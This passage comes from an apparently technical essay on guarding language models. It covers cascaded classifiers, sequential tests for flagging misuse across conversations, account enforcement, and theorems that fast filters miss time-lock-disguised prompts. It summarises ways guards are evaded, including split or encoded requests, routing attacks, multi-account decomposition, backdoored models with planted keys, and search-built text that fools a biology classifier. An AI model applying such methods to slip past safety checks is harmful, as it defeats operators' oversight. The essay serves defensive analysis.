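| 8-billion-parameter guard alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

Escalating 43% of prompts to the large guard closed 57% of the F1 gap between it and the encoder, and escalating 62% closed 76%. Escalating the same shares at random would have closed very roughly 43% and 62%. The encoder's confidence was therefore only a little better than chance at identifying the prompts that needed the large guard.

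The savings were also modest. On single requests, the encoder took 20 milliseconds and the large guard 51. At 62% escalation, the cascade averages 20 + 0.62 × 51, or about 52 milliseconds, so it takes about as long as the large guard alone and is less accurate. At 43%, it saves about 18% of the time. A real service would probably do better, because ordinary traffic contains more easy cases than a safety benchmark and a small model gains a lot from processing many requests at once. Still, an operator should measure the escalation rate on real traffic before adding a first stage, because if most requests need the second check anyway, the first adds computation and missed detections without saving much.

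### Classifiers that run without a GPU

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried even simpler early stages, which run on ordinary processors. Their cascade starts with a filter that looks for fixed text patterns. The second stage is LightGBM, a collection of decision trees that relies mainly on how often words and short character sequences occur. If its score is between 0.35 and 0.65, the prompt goes to Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a graphics processor (GPU).

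On attacks from the same sources as the training data, LightGBM did as well as the neural network, with an F1 of 0.968 against 0.960. Only 1.9% of prompts reached the GPU, but the full cascade had an F1 of 0.911, lower than either classifier alone. Nearly all of the loss came from the pattern filter, since putting it in front of LightGBM had already lowered F1 to 0.909. When an early stage's decisions are final, its errors become errors of the whole gate, however good the later stages are.

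The results were much worse on attacks from five sources not in the training data. LightGBM alone scored 0.412, the neural network alone 0.981 and the cascade 0.573. The cascade missed 1,910 of 3,196 attacks. The neural network misses only about 80 when it checks everything, so more than 1,800 of the missed attacks never reached it. LightGBM had cleared them with high confidence because words absent from its training data had almost no effect on its score. Majhi and colleagues call this confident miscalibration.

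The test set was 97% malicious, so the neural network's score should be compared with the 0.985 that a classifier would have earned by flagging everything. The network caught far more attacks than LightGBM did, but it wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 7 for the cascade. That is too many for any operator to use it with ordinary users at that threshold.

Majhi and colleagues also varied the margin around 0.5. Widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 changed F1 by about 0.001 on familiar attacks but raised it from 0.478 to 0.573 on unfamiliar ones. In another test, on prompts with disguised spelling, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.35 raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.65 and the escalation rate from 3.6% to 34.4%. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because with the same margin in both, the cascade scored 0.43 in this test and 0.94 in the main experiments.

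A wider margin helps, but it is an inefficient way to catch harmful prompts that LightGBM confidently scores as safe. Even with a margin of 0.35, the gate clears any prompt that scores below 0.15 and uses part of its budget to recheck prompts that LightGBM has already scored as probably harmful. Extending the region much further down than up would use more of the budget on harmful prompts with low scores. Training a separate model to choose what to escalate did not solve the problem either, since the cascade with the trained router scored 0.31 on the disguised prompts, while LightGBM alone scored 0.35.

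The study also shows that a stage can cost less but take longer. LightGBM cost an estimated $2.77 per million prompts and the neural network $6.80, but LightGBM took 49 milliseconds per prompt and the network took 24. On the unfamiliar attacks, the cascade cost about half as much as the network alone but took nearly twice as long. An operator who cares about delay should apply the cost formula to milliseconds as well as dollars.

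### When both stages make the same mistakes

Majhi and colleagues found that, on familiar prompts, a simple word-based classifier and the neural network shared only 23% of their errors. They take this as a reason to combine the two. Whether combining them helps depends on how the gate uses their verdicts.

If a gate blocks a request only when both stages flag it, a harmful request gets through when either stage misses it, whether or not the other stage misses it too. Suppose the first stage has 99% recall and the second has 97%, each measured on all harmful requests. Total recall is 97% if the second stage misses everything the first one misses, and 96% if they never miss the same request.

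Overlapping false alarms are a much bigger problem for this kind of gate. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless requests and the second stage would flag 0.5% of all harmless requests if it checked them. If these errors are independent, the gate refuses 0.025% of harmless requests, or 2,500 a day in the example. If the first stage flags every harmless request that the second would flag, the gate refuses 0.5%, or 50,000 a day. In practice, the errors are likely to overlap a good deal, because almost any classifier would rate a question about growing a virus for a vaccine as suspicious.

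Suppose the gate instead runs both guards on every request and blocks when either flags it. If their errors are independent, it misses only 0.03% of harmful requests (1% of 3%). If their misses overlap completely, it misses 1%, no better than the stronger guard alone. The gate also blocks any harmless request that either guard wrongly flags, and every request uses the compute of both guards. So if two guards miss different attacks, that is a good reason to run both on everything or to escalate generously, but a poor reason to use a cascade in which the weaker guard can clear a request by itself.

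When Viola and Jones took a majority vote of three similar face detectors, the detection rate rose from 91.4% to 92.1% at a setting that allowed 50 false detections. They attributed the modest gain to the correlation between the detectors' errors.

### Inputs that the first stage always clears

The recall ceiling applies separately to every family of inputs. Suppose the first stage cannot read a certain language and scores everything written in it as harmless. Its recall on harmful requests in that language is zero, so the cascade's recall on them is 0 × r₂ = 0, however capable the second stage is. As with a single guard, overall recall can hide this failure. If such requests make up 1% of the harmful cases in a test set, the first stage can still reach 99% recall overall, as in the example above.

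In a cascade, the capability gap that matters is between the protected model and the weakest stage that can clear a request on its own. Replacing the second stage with a better model does not narrow this gap.

An operator can look for such gaps by sending a random sample of cleared requests to the second stage. In the example, sampling one cleared request in 1,000 would raise the average cost from 2.0 to about 2.02. If an attacker sent 1,000 requests that the first stage always clears, there would be a 63% chance of sampling at least one. Sampling can reveal the problem but not prevent it, because the protected model would already have received almost all of those requests. To prevent it, the gate has to escalate inputs that the first stage is unlikely to interpret correctly, whatever score it gives them. Majhi and colleagues suggest using the share of unfamiliar character sequences to identify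 these inputs, though they have not yet tested it.

### Attacks on the routing

An attacker may exploit the way a cascade chooses between its stages, even if each stage is individually robust. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved this in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* for classifiers that come with certificates. A certificate guarantees that changing an input by less than a certain amount will not alter that classifier's answer. The cascades they studied return the answer of the first classifier that can certify its own answer.

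Suppose the first classifier cannot certify its label for a picture, so the cascade uses the second classifier, which labels the picture "cat" and certifies that label. For a slightly altered picture, the first classifier may be able to certify the label "dog". Both certificates are correct, because neither classifier's own label changes within the guaranteed distance. But the cascade's label changes from "cat" to "dog", so the cascade is not robust.

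Mangal and colleagues then attacked real cascades of image classifiers. In the worst case, a cascade gave correct and supposedly certified answers on 97% of test images, but correct answers on only 11% under attack. The cascades were almost always less robust than their best single classifier. A weighted vote among the classifiers preserves the guarantee, but it requires running every classifier on every input, which loses the computational savings of a cascade.

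Guards for language models usually lack certificates of this kind, so the numbers do not apply to them. The mechanism still applies, because a small change in wording can move a request from a stage that would have blocked it to one that clears it. Testing each stage separately can miss this, so red-teamers need to attack the whole cascade with the thresholds it will use in deployment.

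## Accumulating evidence over a conversation or an account

A cascade improves its verdict on a request by running a better classifier on it. An operator can also wait for the user's next requests and judge them together. One flag from a weak guard is poor evidence about the user, but three flags within ten turns can be very strong. Statisticians have had an exact rule since the 1940s for deciding when the evidence is strong enough.

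### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses while the data are still arriving. Here the hypotheses are that a user is misusing the service and that the use is ordinary. Abraham Wald developed the test during the Second World War, after a US Navy captain complained that weapons trials continued long after an experienced officer could see the result, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

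After each turn (one message from the user and the model's reply), the operator works out how much more likely the guard's verdict is under misuse than under ordinary use. The logarithms of these ratios add up to a running total:

total = sum over turns of ln[ P(verdict | misuse) / P(verdict | ordinary use) ]

The test raises an alarm when the total reaches an upper boundary and clears the user when it reaches a lower one. In between, it waits for another turn. If α is the false alarm rate the operator will accept (the share of ordinary users who set off an alarm) and β is the miss rate, the boundaries are:

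upper boundary = ln[(1 − β)/α]

lower boundary = ln[β/(1 − α)]

The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) derive these in a few lines. Let B be the upper boundary before taking the logarithm. Every sequence of verdicts that ends in an alarm is at least B times as likely under misuse as under ordinary use. The chance of an alarm under misuse, 1 − β, is therefore at least B times the chance under ordinary use, α, so α is at most (1 − β)/B. Setting α equal to this bound gives the formula, and the same argument works for the lower boundary.

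Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low as that test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A screener with the same error rates therefore cannot catch misuse sooner on average than this test does, even by taking longer to clear ordinary users. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that each hypothesis specifies one known distribution.

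### Three flags from a weak guard

Suppose a guard flags 30% of turns in misuse and 1% in ordinary use. It would fail as an input gate, because it misses most harmful turns and flags ten times as much harmless traffic as a 0.1% limit allows. If the operator wants a false alarm rate of 0.1% per user and a miss rate of 5%, the boundaries are 6.86 and −2.99. A flag adds ln(0.30/0.01), or 3.40, to the total, and a clean turn subtracts 0.35.

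Two flags in a row bring the total to 6.80, just short of an alarm. A third flag decides the matter if the user has had no more than nine clean turns so far. Nine clean turns at the start clear the user. One possible conversation looks like this:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard's verdict | clean | flag | clean | clean | flag | clean | flag |
| Running total | −0.35 | 3.05 | 2.71 | 2.36 | 5.76 | 5.42 | 8.82 (alarm) |

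The total rises by an average of 0.78 per turn under misuse and falls by an average of 0.31 under ordinary use. Dividing the expected final total by these rates gives an expected length of about 8 turns under misuse and 10 under ordinary use. This assumes the total stops exactly at a boundary, but the third flag usually carries it well past 6.86. With that overshoot included, the averages are 10.4 turns under misuse and 10.1 under ordinary use. The overshoot also makes the test stricter than the operator asked for. Its actual false alarm rate is about 0.03%, and its miss rate is about 4%. A fixed-length test would need 19 turns from every user to meet the same two limits.

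Clean turns count in the user's favour, which is an advantage over banning people after a set number of flags. With this guard, an ordinary user collects about ten flags in 1,000 turns, and a ten-flag rule would treat that person the same as someone who collected ten flags in twelve turns.

Lowering the false alarm rate also adds little delay. Reducing the limit from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the upper boundary by 2.30, and reaching it takes about three more turns of misuse. The operator may well want the lower limit, because the base rate problem applies to users as much as to requests. If 100 of a million users are misusing the service, a test with the original limits catches 95 of them and could also raise up to 1,000 false alarms. An alarm from that test justifies a closer look at the account but not an automatic ban.

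### When the guard's error rates are wrong

The 30% and 1% in the example are averages, and individual users vary. With these scores, a user's total tends to rise only if the guard flags more than about 9% of their turns. If the guard flags 5% of an attacker's requests, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through the first nine turns without a flag and being cleared.

In the extreme case, a capability gap leaves the guard unable to interpret some form of misuse, and it may flag those turns at the same 1% rate as ordinary ones. If so, the test will clear the attacker as often as it clears everyone else. Adding more verdicts won't help, because that averages out only the guard's random errors.

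Innocent specialists can set off false alarms. If the guard flags 10% of a vaccine researcher's turns, the chance of an alarm is about 33% instead of 0.1%. An operator who knew that 10% was normal for this person could use that rate in the formula. Each flag would then add only 1.10 to the total, and an alarm would take at least seven flags.

Assuming independence is also unrealistic, because false alarms on one subject tend to come together. The test counts three such flags as three pieces of evidence when they reflect one mistake. In the worst case, every new subject an ordinary user raises has a 1% chance of ending in an alarm. Tze Leung Lai proved in 1981 that Wald's test is still close to optimal for many kinds of dependent data when the permitted error rates are very small (cited in Bartroff and Tartakovsky, *Beyond boundaries*, 2024). But the operator then has to calculate the likelihood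 of the whole sequence, which requires a model of how one flag affects the chance of the next. A crude alternative is to count repeated flags on one subject as a single flag.

The optimality proof also assumes that the gate flags each of a user's turns at random with a fixed probability. An attacker who sees which turns the gate blocks can change the later ones, so the flag rate under misuse may fall during the conversation. The 30% flag rate should therefore be measured on red-teamers who were free to adapt, and it may still not hold for attackers who behave differently from them.

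### Why no user should be cleared for good

Wald designed his test for questions whose answer stays the same throughout, such as whether a batch of shells is defective, but users can change. Somebody may ask ordinary questions for a month before attempting misuse, or a thief may take over an old account. If nine clean turns permanently cleared a user, the guard would not screen anything that came afterwards.

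Removing the lower boundary does not solve this, although it does keep false alarms rare. The chance that an ordinary user's total ever reaches 6.86 is at most about 0.1%, however many turns they send. But after 1,000 ordinary turns, the total would be around −309, and if misuse then began, it would take about 400 turns to reach the alarm.

E. S. Page's cumulative sum test, published in 1954, fixes the problem by never letting the total fall below zero:

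new total = max(0, old total + score for this turn)

The total still triggers an alarm when it reaches the upper boundary, but a long run of good behaviour does not delay the alarm. With the example guard and a boundary of 6.86, misuse that starts after 1,000 ordinary turns triggers an alarm 10 or 11 turns later on average, as quickly as misuse by a new user.

With Page's test, however, false alarms recur. An ordinary user sets one off about once in 19,500 turns, so someone who sends 1,000 turns has about a 5% chance of at least one. On a service with 10 million ordinary turns a day, the guard would flag 100,000 turns and the test would raise roughly 500 alarms. Raising the boundary makes false alarms rarer much faster than it delays detection, but no boundary prevents them for a user who stays long enough. Operators should therefore limit false alarms per thousand turns or per month instead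 of per user.

*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) credits George Moustakides with proving in 1986 that Page's test has the shortest worst-case detection delay among all tests with at least a given average time between false alarms. The result holds under much the same conditions as the optimality result for Wald's test, including known distributions before and after the change.

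*SafeDream* (2026) applies Page's formula to a guard's scores instead of its yes-or-no flags, which keeps more of the information in each turn. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. When the total is high but still below the alarm threshold, the system runs a further check, much as a cascade does. If the operator of a long-running service subtracts exactly the harmless average, an ordinary user's total does not tend to fall, and chance fluctuations will eventually raise it to the threshold. Subtracting somewhat more than the average prevents most of these false alarms but slows detection.

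### Turns that look harmless one at a time

A running total works only if the individual turns of a harmful conversation look at least slightly worse than ordinary ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this by applying Page's rule to 6,000 conversations in which attackers spread misuse over several turns. The rule raised an alarm in 12.1% of the conversations where the misuse succeeded and in 15.1% of the others, because single turns looked ordinary. A simple keyword scorer rated half of these conversations, so a good guard would probably do better, but no choice of boundary could make a running total work if the scores don't separate harmful turns from ordinary ones.

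Other results are more encouraging. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also found that detectors limited to single prompts miss misuse spread over many requests, but that detectors with access to the history show promise. In *SpecGuard* (2026), a monitor caught more harmful conversations when it used evidence from across the turns, both by the halfway point and by the end, on all three datasets.

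Some of the evidence is hard to interpret because harmful conversations in test sets are often longer than the ones they are compared with. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a risk score for whole sessions that runs alongside the usual checks on each turn. On one public collection, the score distinguished gradual escalation from short, direct attacks, but the two groups differed in length and neither was harmless. A search of 200,000 real English-language sessions found only 59 that escalated. In distinguishing these from 59 harmless sessions, the number of turns alone had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a simple version of the risk score. The sample is far too small to be conclusive, but any test of a session-level guard should compare its predictions with those based on conversation length alone.

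If each turn looks harmless on its own, the guard has to read them together. An operator could rerun it on the whole conversation after every turn, but each rerun is another chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Successive checks of one conversation share most of their text, so their errors overlap and the real figure is likely to be lower. To guarantee an overall rate of 0.1% without knowing the overlap, the operator would have to cut the rate per check to 0.0001%. Wald's boundaries need no such correction because they already account for a check after every turn. The same problem arises within a single answer, where some output guards smooth their scores over many tokens before deciding.

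### Account thresholds at OpenAI

OpenAI applies a looser version of this reasoning to whole accounts. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), accounts that reach defined thresholds of cyber risk may go to automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. Reviewers consider the account's overall potential for misuse, the user's apparent intent, and any patterns of escalation. Responses range from extra monitoring and stricter blocking to suspension or a ban. OpenAI can also restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities or ask the user to apply to a programme for verified security professionals.

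The threshold serves as an upper boundary, and the review is a second stage that can correct a false alarm before it harms the user. The card gives no numerical thresholds or error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the system resembles Wald's or Page's test. A formal test would at least let the company estimate how many innocent accounts to expect in the review queue.

OpenAI has changed how much it relies on this evidence. For the earlier GPT-5.3 Codex, it used signals about the user to move suspicious accounts to a less capable model. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced that downgrade with a mix of blocks on single messages and measures against users. Human review is possible only where OpenAI retains the data. Some business customers have agreements under which it does not, and for them it relies on classifiers that block individual messages,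 unless the user has joined the verified programme.

OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. The programme for verified professionals partly addresses this problem. In terms of Wald's test, it sets a separate expected flag rate for legitimate security researchers, so their normal work no longer counts as strong evidence against them.

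Accounts shared by many people cause a different problem. A company may build an app on OpenAI's models and send all its customers' requests through one account. With the guard in the example, misuse would have to make up about 28% of that account's turns before the total tended to rise, so one attacker among thousands of customers would go unnoticed. Banning the account would also cut off every customer. OpenAI lets such companies attach a safety identifier to each request, so it can keep a separate record for each end user and act against only the one responsible.

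### Harm that comes too early or from too many accounts

Evidence accumulated over ten turns comes too late to stop a harmful answer on the first. In the example, an alarm cannot occur before the third turn and has only a 16% chance of occurring by the fifth. Even if the gate blocked every turn the guard flagged, about seven of the first ten harmful requests would still reach the protected model.

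This problem is less serious when the harm requires many answers. When designing safeguards for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concluded that someone seeking a biological weapon would have to probe the model persistently over weeks or months. If so, an alarm on the tenth turn could still come in time. When one answer does most of the damage, as with working malware, the gate has to catch the request for it.

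A total kept for each account also resets to zero when the user opens a new account. OpenAI's measures against people who return under several accounts work only when it can tell that the accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) shows that this limits every defence that tracks history. If the service cannot link an attacker's identities and may refuse only a small share of requests, the attack's chance of success approaches 100% as attempts increase, even against the best possible policy. All the practical defences tested did worse than that policy.

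*TwinGate* (2026) tries to link related requests by their content when the service cannot trace them to one user, and reports catching much more misuse than earlier methods. However, linking by content can make unrelated innocent requests look like parts of one harmful project. For example, a thousand chemistry students who each asked about a different step would together ask for most of a synthesis.

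## Checking whether the guard can read what the model can read

If the guard cannot recover the meaning of an input at all, for example because the input is in a language that only the protected model can process, adding up verdicts over many turns does not help. Lowering the threshold does not help either, because the guard then flags more harmless requests in that language along with more harmful ones.

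An operator can train the guard on the missing language and then look for the next gap. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some models, no amount of training will close every gap if the guard is much faster than the model it protects. They published a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, in 2026.

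### Puzzles that take a set time to open

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. It locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. Their puzzle asks for the value of:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here r is a random number, n is the product of two large secret primes, and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The direct method starts with r and squares it t times, taking the remainder each time. Each squaring uses the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed up the work. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can use them to replace the exponent 2^t with one that has no more digits than n. If t is a billion, the solver has to do a billion squarings, while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

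Whoever makes the puzzle also chooses t, so an attacker could pick one that the protected model has time to solve and the guard does not.

### Why a fast guard cannot tell the prompts apart

Ball and colleagues imagine two programs that write prompts. The harmless program imitates ordinary users and, like any language model, uses random numbers to choose its words. The adversarial program is the same, except that it replaces the random numbers with a string containing a time-lock puzzle and a harmful instruction encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The string looks random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the resulting prompts look as ordinary as the harmless ones.

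The proof also uses a specially designed protected model. It works out which numbers produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. If it finds no instruction, it answers the prompt normally. On almost all harmless prompts, it behaves exactly like the model it was built from.

Now suppose a fast guard could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, flagging 90% of the adversarial ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Someone could then use the guard to test whether a string of unknown origin contains a puzzle. They would write a prompt using the string in place of random numbers, then run the guard on the prompt. A flag would be strong evidence of a puzzle. Writing the prompt and running the guard are both quick, so this test would take far less time than solving the puzzle. But the proof assumes that the puzzles look random to every program that runs in far less time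 than it takes to solve them, so no such guard can exist.

The guard must therefore flag both kinds of prompt at almost the same rate at any threshold, so its AUC is about 0.5. If the operator lets it flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, it catches about 0.1% of the adversarial ones. This is true of every fast guard, however much data its developers trained it on.

In the formal theorem, "much faster" means that the guard's running time is well below t^ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and t were a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only guards that take far fewer than a million steps. A guard that uses a twentieth of the model's computing time is far too slow for the theorem to apply. Ball and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability", which is more than they proved. That conclusion may still be nearly true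 for this puzzle, because cryptographers believe that solving it takes nearly t steps in sequence.

The number of sequential steps a guard can perform depends on how long it runs, and only loosely on how many parameters it has. In principle, a small guard could solve the same puzzles as the protected model if it ran for as long.

### What the theorem assumes and what follows from it

The theorem depends on an unproven cryptographic assumption that repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who does not know the primes. Decades of experience support this assumption, but a large quantum computer would break it. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof can use them.

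The attack also requires harmless prompts to be varied enough to hide a puzzle in. It would fail against a service that accepted only a few hundred fixed questions, because the service could check each prompt against a list. Any chatbot that accepts free text probably allows enough variety.

The guard's developers may query the protected model as often as they like while training the guard, but once deployed, the guard has no access to the model's weights or activations. The theorem therefore does not cover a linear probe, which reads the model's activations.

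The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that the model is specially designed. The theorem shows that there are models no fast external guard can protect, so no general method can build a fast guard for every model. This matters most to people who have to screen a model without knowing how it works inside, such as a regulator or a company that rents another firm's model. Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have access to model weights for this reason.

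The theorem does not show that a particular guard fails to protect a particular model. Most operators use a model produced by ordinary training, which has no obvious reason to include learning how to recover the random numbers used to generate a prompt and solve a puzzle hidden in them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) gives a stronger reading, that the results "always hold for any filter-based alignment system". This is correct if it means no such system has a general guarantee, but the theorem does not show that every such system has a hole.

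Ball and colleagues concede in the 2025 version that their model's behaviour is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have repeatedly foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole over $60 million from programs running on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case. These precedents are a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but they are weak evidence about how likely this weakness is to matter in practice, because contrived weaknesses that never lead to an attack don't become famous.

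A follow-up by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They borrowed the idea of hiding a request behind computation, but used a very simple disguise instead of cryptography, and got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots. Quanta Magazine attributes this to filters that were too weak to decode the request. Ball and colleagues describe the same work as defeating the safety mechanisms inside the models, so it is unclear how much it shows about separate guards.

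Ball and colleagues also ran small tests on two downloadable guards, using 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts in plain text, and between 66% and 88% when the researchers disguised them in five simple ways. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and between 78% and 92% in disguise. The disguises clearly made Llama Guard less effective, while ShieldGemma already missed most of the prompts in plain text. But these figures don't show whether the protected model could understand the disguised prompts, and any it couldn't understand would be harmless.

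The 2025 version also extends the theorem to guards of any practical speed, including ones slower than the protected model. These versions of the theorem require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Operators who trained their own model can probably disregard this case, but those who download one from an unknown source have more reason to worry, because its maker could have planted a key.

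### Harm that becomes clear only later

An output guard has more information than an input gate because it sees the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove a limit for these guards too. This time they assume that the guard can use more computing time than the model but has no way to recognize harm, which becomes clear only after somebody acts on the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of clients.

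In the proof, another specially designed model writes answers that look like a harmless model's but contain a locked message. Opening the message takes far longer than the guard can run, so the guard flags harmful and harmless answers at almost the same rate. The message's effect appears only in the outside world, which has no such time limit.

This premise fits some harms much better than others. Ball and colleagues point out that an output guard is trivial to build if it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. A chemist can recognize instructions for making a nerve agent by reading them, so the theorem is not very relevant to a guard meant to block them. It is more relevant to long plans and complicated software, whose effects even an expert may not foresee.

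### Detecting an attack without understanding it

A guard may be able to block a disguised request without understanding it, just by noticing that the text is strange. Most real disguises do look strange, unlike the prompts in the theorem, which look completely ordinary. But research on image classifiers gives some reason to doubt that detecting a disguise is much easier than understanding it.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) stud ​ies pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. A detector here is a classifier that can reject a picture instead of labelling it. Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that withstands alterations up to size ε can build a classifier that withstands alterations up to ε/2 and never rejects a picture.

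Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat by at most ε/2. The new classifier runs the detector and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within range and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered one, and therefore within ε of the original. A robust detector either rejects a picture that close to the original or labels it correctly, so the label of the accepted picture must be "cat".

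The search would take far too long to run, so the result is mainly useful for checking whether claims are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any yet built. One detector's claimed 75% accuracy under attack implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against alterations half as large, but the best known classifier had only 30% accuracy against alterations of that size. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and later researchers broke many of the detectors.

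The theorem does not carry over to language, because it assumes that the distance between inputs can be measured and that the attacker stays within a set distance. That limit is reasonable for images, since a cat is still recognizable after a small change to the pixels. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Tramèr co-wrote, explains why text has no comparable limit. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt, so an attacker can change the prompt in any way. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, while an image label is clearly right or wrong.

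*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detecting an adversarial input with mitigating it, which means answering correctly despite it. For classifiers, a defence that does one can be turned into a defence that does the other. For example, an input is suspicious if a robust second classifier disagrees with the first. This test fails for language models because two good written answers to the same question nearly always differ, so disagreement is not evidence of an attack. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The task is as artificial as the model in Ball and colleagues' proof, but it shows that a system can sometimes be defended against attacks that cannot be detected.

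Tramèr's way of checking claims is still useful for guards. Suppose a vendor says that a small guard catches 99% of harmful requests in any disguise and passes 99% of harmless requests in the same disguises. To tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the guard has to recover at least some of their meaning. The claim therefore implies that a small model can partly decode every one of these disguises, which a buyer can test directly. A guard that flags every disguised request doesn't need to decode anything, but it also refuses every harmless request written in an unusual format.

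### What a disguise costs the attacker

Cunningham and colleagues found this kind of gap in an earlier set of Anthropic classifiers, in which a guard built from Claude Haiku 3.5 checked inputs. The guard missed harmful requests that attackers had split up and scattered through a longer, harmless-looking input. The meaning appeared only after the protected model had put the pieces together. The attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, which is one reason the team switched to an exchange classifier.

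The disguises also made the protected model less capable. The team tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in plain text, 32.3% under the first disguise and 49% under the second. Guessing among the four options would get about 25%, so the model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise and about half under the second.

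This loss of accuracy partly compensates for a weak guard. An attacker who disguises a request well enough to get past the guard may receive a wrong answer, and a novice has no easy way to tell. Errors also accumulate over several steps. If a project needed five correct answers in a row, each with the same chance of being right as an answer to a GPQA question, it would succeed 22% of the time in plain text, but only 0.4% and 3% of the time under the two disguises. Real projects allow for checking and second attempts, so the true difference is probably smaller.

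Disguising an input can reduce the model's ability, but an operator should not count on this for protection, because the reduction varies so much from one disguise to another. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

### Why the cost falls as models improve

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks lowered models' scores on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested several Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much stronger Opus 4.6. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Nine of the jailbreaks did not encode the text and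 lowered the stronger models' scores only a little, so the average loss from those that did encode it is somewhat larger than these figures.

The stronger models did better largely because they could decode more. In transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding the question had a 0.79 correlation with accuracy in answering it. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode four disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not.

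This directly measures a capability gap between models that an operator might well pair. Cunningham and colleagues built one of their guards from Haiku 4.5. A guard trained from that model might still learn to flag disguised text as suspicious, but it probably could not tell whether a disguised request was harmful.

Upgrading the protected model while keeping the same guard therefore increases the risk in two ways. The new model can understand disguises that neither the guard nor the old model could decode, and it gives better answers to the disguised requests that the old model already understood. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, and disguising a request probably reduces the quality of their answers even less.

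Jailbreaks may continue to reduce performance for longer on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Averaged over all the models, they reduced scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning, and by 12.0% on a biology test that relies mainly on recall. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost an average of 40%. A disguise may therefore be good enough for getting a fact from the model but much less useful for having it run a long project.

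Another test used 25 harmful prompts to measure which jailbreaks got past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier. Most almost never did, however much they reduced the model's ability. Some complex disguises got past it between 52% and 92% of the time, but they lowered the model's score by about a third. In these cases, the loss of ability does protect the operator.

The strongest attack in the study got past the classifier at least 92% of the time and reduced the model's capability by less than 5%. It uses automated search to find text that misleads the classifier, and leaves the question readable. A guard can therefore fail badly on a request it can understand. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers' safety cases for the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

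### Auditing what each model understands

An operator can measure the capability gap with a comprehension audit instead of waiting for attackers to find it. The audit divides possible inputs into regions by language, length, medium, format and specialist field, then tests what the protected model and the guard each understand in every region.

The operator can test the protected model with harmless questions that have known answers, because a refusal to answer a harmful question could look like a failure to understand it. The operator puts the questions into the form that defines the region, for example by translating them or placing them deep inside a long document, and counts how many the model answers correctly.

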